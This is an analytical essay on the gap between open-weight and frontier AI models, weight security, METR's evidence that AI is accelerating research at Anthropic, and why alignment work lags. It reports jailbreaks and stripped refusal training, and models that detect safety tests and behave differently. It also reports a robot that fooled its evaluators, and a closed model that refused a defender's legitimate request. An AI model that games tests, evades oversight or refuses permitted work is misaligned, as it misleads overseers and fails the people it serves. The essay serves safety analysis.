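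In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release. In one test, the models had to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). By this measure, an open-weight developer had nearly caught up in four months.

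On longer attacks, GLM-5.3 was further behind. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios, the best result the firm had seen from an open-weight model. But closed models had started making this kind of progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. Tests of a particular ability therefore give defenders a better idea of when criminals will have it than a general index, which could be wrong by several months.

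### Unreleased models and closed rivals

Most of these comparisons leave out closed developers' unreleased models. In charts that Kaplan published in December 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's own version of the capability index. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 181.8 in September and another that scored 186.3 in November, and that it was already using the second one internally. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, but Anthropic had no index score for it.

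A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's public models usually trail its internal ones by two or three months. If so, and if open-weight models trail the public ones by four to seven months, then open-weight models are roughly six to ten months behind the best models that exist. This sum is rough because it combines results from different tests, and because open-weight developers may also delay releasing their models.

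A careful developer's nearest rivals are other closed developers, and its lead over them can be much shorter. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, slightly less than Claude Opus 5.5 had scored in September. If anything, this comparison overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. Karnofsky's hypothetical developer, Magma, had a lead of at least six months. A developer about two months ahead can pause for a few weeks and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead in a longer pause unless its rivals paused too.

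### How others catch up

Leading developers now publish little about their best methods, but their own researchers have to know them. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." An employee who moves to a competitor knows much of the same information. There is little public evidence of how many months such moves save the competitor, though the redactions suggest that Anthropic considers the knowledge valuable. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk.

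To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are training material that would otherwise take experts or long experiments to produce. The stronger model's owner can close accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, or hide the reasoning the model produces before it answers, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers.

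Nathan Lambert thinks people overestimate the importance of distillation. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that it helps Chinese companies keep up on benchmarks but is "not a panacea," and that restricting it would not determine how far behind they are. He attributes their progress on established tests mainly to plenty of talent and enough computing power. He expects closed developers to pull ahead in everyday professional work, where they can train on what large numbers of users do with their models.

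The case of Mythos Preview gives Lambert some support. Anthropic gave the model only to selected security teams, so competitors had little chance to collect its answers, yet within months GLM-5.3 came close to matching it at writing attacks. GLM-5.3's developer could still have distilled weaker models that anyone could pay to use.

Z.ai gave a simpler explanation, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026): "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Post-training is everything a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. The added training included practice at hacking tasks in a controlled environment, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's multistage scenarios. It also scored zero on an Anthropic test that required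 taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 scored 4% on that test, and Mythos Preview scored 6%.

If Z.ai's account is accurate, developers can independently rediscover a capability very quickly. A competitor that already has a good base model may only need to learn that a skill is possible and then train for it. Announcing a dangerous capability warns defenders, but it also shows other developers what to aim for. Keeping quiet might gain the developer some time, but it leaves defenders unprepared.

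### Theft of weights

Theft of a model can suddenly end its developer's lead, because the thief benefits even from methods the developer never published. If the stolen model is unreleased, it may be better than anything competitors sell.

A model's files are easy to move. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In a common format that uses one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 43 minutes.

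One defense against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Since a language model's answers are mostly text, customers need far less data than a thief does. At 10 megabits per second, copying 300 gigabytes of weights would take about three days, and copying a model ten times larger would take about a month, which gives the developer time to notice. Developers can also encrypt the weights when they aren't in use, let very few employees handle them, and require two people to approve any copy.

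A model's weights get harder to protect as the model becomes more useful. Every data center that runs the model needs a copy of them, and researchers want quick access to them for experiments. A foreign intelligence service can spend years on one target, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. Keeping out such an attacker requires vetting staff and checking suppliers as well as securing computers.

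Theft is hard to measure because thieves have no reason to announce it and victims may never find out. But at least one leading company seems to think its security needs work. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to focus on weight security and alignment research, 机器之心 reported. Security work adds to a careful developer's lead only if it takes less time than it saves, and six weeks is a large part of a two-month lead.

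### Why a release can't be undone

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the access that a thief would give one buyer. It can later delete its own files, but not the copies on other people's computers, and those people can pass them on. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year after the release, the developer can't withdraw the model. Governments also can't later agree to keep that level of capability out of circulation. People can also train the model further, which may make it more dangerous.

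Most protections against misuse depend on control over access. A company that runs a closed model can watch how people use it, screen requests with a second model, ban abusive customers, and fix weaknesses. AISI notes that a developer can't apply any of these measures for every user once the weights are public. The remaining protection is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which a person who has the weights can often remove without losing the model's abilities. Vonk puts the cost of removing this training from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

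Users of some open-weight models may not need to remove any safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

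CAISI's tests qualify this finding. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when testers used a publicly available trick for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without mentioning such a purpose. The model seems to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the result could do, so its refusals would do little to stop an attacker who leaves out the motive.

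Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and let selected security partners test the model for two weeks before releasing the weights. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells Claude, but AISI also encountered few refusals when it tested open-weight models.

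Closed models are not secure either. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each way worked across many kinds of request. But xAI and Google can still repair their models for everyone at once.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models let people run AI on their own computers without sending private data to a company. A hospital or a government department can adapt one to its needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI acknowledges these benefits alongside the risks.

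Some safety research also requires the weights. Researchers need to look inside a model and alter it to find out what it computes before it answers, or whether a bad aim survives training. One AISI team's work partly depends on this. Open weights also make it easier to check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and published what it found without needing Z.ai's permission. METR, by contrast, had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

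Open models help defenders as well. In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a closed commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers need advanced tools as much as the large organizations that got early access to Mythos Preview. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this argument goes too far because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

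The political argument for open weights is that they keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. This matters for the deployment problem because Karnofsky's scenario ends with the danger that people will use obedient AI to seize power. Lambert expects governments to support open models as AI becomes more powerful, to keep control from concentrating in a few companies. He also thinks a U.S. ban wouldn't work. Training a model slightly below the frontier costs little compared with running AI for millions of customers, so another country would eventually release one.

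Lambert's point about bans is strongest for models that many developers can afford to build. Only a few developers are at the open-weight frontier so far, and he expects the Chinese ones to have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of 2026. If one of them stopped releasing its best models, the gap could grow by months, which would help defenders even if another developer replaced it later.

Delaying the release of weights would preserve some of these benefits better than others. Much safety research can use a year-old model, as can a hospital that wants to keep its records private, so both could wait while defenders prepared for a new capability. But a year-old model is a weak check on a company or government that has a much better one. The case for releasing the most capable models immediately therefore depends mainly on how the danger of concentrated power compares with that of misuse,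 which can't be settled by measuring the gap.

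## What changes when AI does the research

A developer that wants to catch up with the frontier needs chips, data and people who know how to train large models, and such people are scarce. AI that can do a researcher's job would largely remove this obstacle, because a developer that has the model can run as many copies as its chips allow. A company or government with plenty of money but no research team could then join the race.

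Computing power would become the main limit, since a developer needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

rate of software progress = constant × (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. Labor is research work by people or AI, and compute is the computing power available for experiments.

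Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power but an equally good research staff. By this formula, it progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the leader's rate. If AI does all the research at both companies, the follower can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, even if its model is just as good, and its rate falls to 10% of the leader's. Real followers do better because they can copy what the leader has found. But the formula suggests that automation helps groups with many chips and few experts and hurts those with the opposite mix.

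### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed public evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

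Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate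 the speedup, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, but it was substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight. An employee who finishes a task 12 times sooner may still have to wait for a training run, or find that the experiment wasn't worth doing.

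Part of the speedup may have other causes. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new way of training models can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

Tadepalli thinks METR overestimates AI's share of the speedup, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts that share below half. In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labor by 3.5 doubles the rate of progress, but so does doubling both labor and compute. If extra compute caused much of the speedup at Anthropic, a follower that obtained an equally good AI researcher would still need to buy a lot of chips to match it.

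Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

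### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic had given the public a lower estimate. In a risk report published in August, it described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

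In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR had been harsher in May about the previous risk report, published in February, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026).

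The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer meets this threshold if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI automation must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

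### The work that AI can't yet do

Even very fast AI may not speed up research much if people still have to do part of the work. If AI does half of a researcher's job instantly, the whole job goes only twice as fast. If it does 90%, the job goes at most ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

Judgment is the part of research most likely to be left to people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of publicly available models in November. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In its earlier results, this length doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows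 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but did worse at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This pattern fits the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

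Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has a model in which the unautomated work limits the speedup but still allows a large one. As METR's *Notes* summarize it, the starting point is Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. In the simplest version, where each took half of a researcher's time before AI,

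output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The eightfold rise in code is also evidence against a strict bottleneck, where code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. In that case, even if AI made coding instantaneous, a researcher could at most double the other work by spending the whole day on it, and would then need only twice as much code. So either much of the extra code is useful, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

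Some of this code is probably waste. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, and people ask it for tools they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code that remains after correcting for this is worthless, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.7-fold, and output about 1.6-fold. Some of Kwa's colleagues think he concludes too much from a single number. Researchers who work faster also have to wait for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labor by 2.8 while compute stays the same speeds up software progress only about 1.8-fold.

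Cotra works backward from METR's estimate to the increase in research labor it implies. A model's capability depends on both software and training compute, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. This is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls, but the polls are too rough to confirm it. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic has also added a lot of experimental compute, the increase in labor could be much smaller.

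*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That depends on AI taking over more of the work that now needs judgment. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life."

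Forecasts of how AI will change AI research have varied widely. Kwa published a model in February 2026 that had AI doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The cap on the speedup is real, but nobody knows how soon AI will raise it.

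### Does the leader pull away?

One prediction is that the leader's advantage will grow, because it will have the best AI researcher before anyone else and use it to build a better one. The leader can also keep that model private, so that competitors can't use it or train on its answers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as ordinary users do, so they can do far more even with the same model.

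The opposite prediction is that followers get the same research ability some months later and speed up too. Knowing how the leader automated its research would help them, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Once open-weight models are good enough at research, groups that could never have hired a team of experts could start developing AI too, and each new developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

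Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of capability a month, with the follower six months behind. AI then doubles the leader's speed to two units a month. In the table, the gap is the difference in their capabilities, and the lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability.

| Months after the leader speeds up | If the follower's speed doubles six months later | If the follower never speeds up |
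|---|---|---|
| 0 | gap 6 units, lag 6 months | gap 6 units, lag 6 months |
| 6 | gap 12 units, lag 6 months | gap 12 units, lag 6 months |
| 12 | gap 12 units, lag 6 months | gap 18 units, lag 9 months |
| 18 | gap 12 units, lag 6 months | gap 24 units, lag 12 months |

If a follower stays six months behind the leader and doubles its speed when it reaches the point where the leader did, the gap between them still grows from 6 to 12 units, because the leader now covers 12 units in six months. A wider gap in test scores therefore doesn't by itself show that followers are taking longer to catch up.

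A follower might also get a good AI researcher but lack the chips to use it fully. If the follower's speed rises to only 1.5 units a month after six months, then by month 18 it is 18 units, or nine months, behind.

### What would tell the predictions apart

The lag in months is the most direct evidence, but it takes time to change. It stays at six months for the first half year in both columns of the table, because the follower is still doing work that the leader did at its old speed. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month if the follower never speeds up.

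On Epoch's general index, open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones up to October 2025. If closed developers doubled their speed then and open-weight developers' speed stayed the same, the lag would have been about four months by mid-March 2026, which matches Epoch's average for January to May. But a one-month increase is weak evidence, because a stricter rule for what counts as catching up changes the estimate by two months. On the same assumptions, the lag would have reached 7.5 months by October 2026, which should be long enough to distinguish from three. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months covers only hacking, so it isn't a clean test.

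It also matters who has the compute for experiments. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If developers that are behind can't raise money on this scale, an AI that is good at research will help them less than it helps the leaders. But total spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much is left for research.

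Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks similar measures, including the number of experiments and how much code staff change. Figures from the leading developers alone can show that they are speeding up, but finding out whether their lead is growing would also require comparable figures from the developers behind them.

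It would also help to know whether open-weight models can already do useful AI research, which benchmark scores don't show. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same chips, letting some use an open-weight model and others the leader's best model, and comparing how much each team improves a training method over a few months. Public contests offer a cheaper check. METR has sorted human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. If agents running on open-weight models regularly set records there, followers would have at least some of the leader's research ability. But a trick that works on a small model may not work in a frontier training run.

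### A longer lead, but less time

If the leader pulls away, it gains time to make its systems safe, but faster progress also gives it more new capability to make safe each month. Suppose the leader's safety team can deal with one unit of new capability a month, which was enough before the speedup. If progress rises to two units a month, the team falls one unit further behind every month. After 18 months, it has a backlog of 18 units and needs an 18-month pause to catch up.

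If the follower never sped up, it is 24 units behind and gains one a month, so it needs 24 months to reach the leader's present level. (The table gives a lag of 12 months because the leader covered the same ground twice as fast.) The leader can finish its safety work with six months to spare. If the follower's speed doubled, it needs only six months, and the leader's safety team will still have 12 units of work left when the follower catches up.

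Automation could also speed up the safety work. If the safety team's pace doubled along with everything else, no backlog would build up. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer gives its safety researchers enough compute for that. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

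Outside reviewers have the same trouble keeping up. METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, by then it had made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

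## Why alignment work can fall behind

A longer lead helps a careful developer only if its safety work keeps up with its models, and nothing guarantees that it will. A company that falls behind on capabilities soon hears about it from its customers. If it falls behind on alignment, it may notice nothing until a model does serious harm. The argument that alignment tends to lag has four premises:

- A computer can score a model's capability automatically, but a safe model and one that only appears safe may get the same score.
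- Customers pay for AI that is safe enough to use, which may take less work, and different work, than AI that is robustly safe.
- Developers have to redo or recheck their safety work for each generation of models.
- A capability exists as soon as one developer finds it, but a safety method protects everyone only if everyone adopts it.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote *Safeguarding the safeguards* for governments and foundations that want to fund alignment research. They think such research is very valuable overall, but describe four ways it can backfire.

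### Telling safe from apparently safe

Benchmark scores and users' reactions quickly show when a model becomes more useful. Guest and colleagues point out that a reduction in large-scale risk is harder to see, because disasters depend on rare circumstances and on real-world conditions that a developer can't reproduce before release. Human judges can also misinterpret what they see. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its gripper between the object and the camera, which made evaluators think it had grasped the object.

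Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million actions therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that might not be enough, because Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At that volume, one failure in a million would mean about a thousand failures a month.

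More tests don't help if the model can recognize them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.1%. If its successor behaves identically in real use but detects 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall tenfold, to 0.01%. OpenAI says that newer models do increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

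Capability is also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found, but this doesn't help safety. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Customers will still notice a more useful model, while a developer that can't measure a dangerous capability won't know which precautions it needs.

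A better reply is that researchers can look for bad aims directly, either by studying a model's internal computations (interpretability) or by monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, considered both methods inadequate because "detection is not prevention." That seems too dismissive, since a developer that reliably detected a bad aim could keep the model from being used. But nobody has yet shown that these methods are reliable enough for that.

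Guest and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security, in which alignment work removes the visible problems and leaves the hidden ones. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned when it came out in 2023. Existing methods could apparently have made it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use them, because the chatbot did little harm and made many more people aware of the problem. The same methods might not have worked on more capable models. This argument applies only as long as failures do little harm.

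### What customers pay for

The most common objection to the argument is that unreliable AI sells badly, so companies that want profits will pay for alignment. There is a lot of truth in this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the answers that people rate highly, makes models better at summarizing text and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

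But a model can have one of these benefits without the other. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who tried the earlier version while posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, and gave names and reasons. OpenAI never intended to release that version, and any company would want to fix such an obvious failure. A company has less commercial incentive to fix a flaw that appears only once a model can take power from people, because the flaw costs it no sales beforehand.

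A company also has reasons to spend too little on preventing catastrophes even if it knows the risk. Its competitors may spend their money on getting ahead instead. It keeps much of the value its AI creates, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Profitable alignment work can also speed up capabilities. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. Safeguards need to improve quickly relative to dangerous capabilities, but some alignment work improves capabilities more. A more useful model brings in money for the next training run and can help researchers build its successor. Alignment research also sometimes produces technical ideas that make models more capable, as when interpretability work inspired a way for models to handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues think this last effect is probably small, because so many people are already trying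 to make models more capable. The effect of revenue is harder to dismiss. Profit funds both alignment and capabilities, so it offsets the problem only if enough of the money goes to safety.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to be good for society. Making a very unsafe system somewhat safer can therefore increase the danger.

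Suppose a developer gains *b* by deploying a system and loses *l* if the system causes a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. A self-interested developer deploys when *p* is below *b*/*l*. If society's gain is *B* and its loss is *L*, deployment is worthwhile for society only when *p* is below *B*/*L*. The valley is the range of *p* between these two thresholds.

For example, suppose the developer would gain $10 billion from deployment and lose its entire value of $100 billion in a catastrophe, while society would gain $30 billion and lose $10 trillion. The developer will then accept any risk of catastrophe below 10%, but society should accept only a risk below 0.3%.

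| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer deploy? | Expected effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | None |
| 5% | Yes | Loss of $470 billion |
| 0.1% | Yes | Gain of $20 billion |

If developers hold back at a 20% risk of catastrophe but deploy at 5%, alignment work that only gets them to 5% leaves society worse off unless someone continues the work until the risk is down to 0.1%. The effect is larger when developers share their methods. If a shared method takes five such developers from 20% to 5%, all five will deploy, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe rises from zero to about 23%, assuming their risks are independent.

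However, the valley exists only for developers that would otherwise have waited. If the same five developers had deployed at a 20% risk each, the new method would have cut the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 67% to 23%. Since the deployment problem mostly concerns developers that don't wait, partial alignment methods may do more good than the valley suggests. A developer can also enter the valley by mistake, because it doesn't know its own *p*.

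Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block a deployment whose risk is acceptable to the developer but not to society. They also suggest securing model weights, which limits how many developers can decide whether to deploy a model.

### How much effort goes to safety

Anthropic has published a figure showing that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety research, IT之家 reports.

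The share of Anthropic's effort that goes to safety is probably higher than 6%. Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety filters. Safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could support a much larger share of the researchers. The disclosure doesn't include the share of staff who work on safety. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

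Two news reports disagree about what another number in the disclosure measures. According to IT之家, safety accounted for about 12% of the compute used in research that AI itself carries out. That would be encouraging, because safety would be getting a larger share of the automated work than of the rest. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the 12% as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work used, which doesn't measure how much of that work was on safety.

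Such figures are also easy to inflate, because much research could count as either safety or capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities, since companies may otherwise relabel capabilities work as safety. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check how a company uses its known compute and whether it has any it hasn't declared. Until companies use common definitions and accept outside audits, a 6% share at one company can't be compared with a share reported by another.

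Independent ratings cover more companies but measure effort less directly. For the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grades in four of the six categories show where companies do best:

| Category | Best grade | Middle grade | Companies with an F |
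|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | 2 |
| Governance and accountability | B | D- | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | 6 |

This pattern fits the premise that companies do less about dangers customers don't notice. Publishing documents and writing policies takes fewer resources than making sure people stay in control of very powerful AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that no company had presented a convincing plan for doing so.

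But the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba didn't answer the survey, and neither did xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all got an F overall. Some low grades may therefore reflect how little a company discloses. The index also doesn't measure how safely any particular model behaves.

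Some companies accept costs that the market doesn't impose. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, listed decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concern for safety, such as making $500 billion in compute deals and weakening its promises to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which lists costly decisions the company made in favor of safety, including strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Amodei describes the strategy as a "race to the top," in which a company at the frontier raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible.

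Amodei's list is good evidence that a company can do more than its customers demand. But most of the items concern misuse, regulation or foreign rivals rather than whether a model has hidden aims. They also depend on the company's leaders remaining willing to make these sacrifices.

### Checking each generation again

If a safety assessment stayed valid for later models, developers could build on it and gradually catch up. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and that the same conclusion would hold for future models within a specified scope.

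Less than four months after METR published that review, Anthropic produced a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It revised the report within three weeks, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. Later reports can reuse parts of earlier ones, but that may not reduce the safety team's total workload much. If half of the work carries over but new models come out twice as often, the team is as busy as before.

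Developers also have to keep checking their existing safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that it didn't notice for eleven months. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a failure to apply a known method, which should be much easier to avoid than a failure to invent one.

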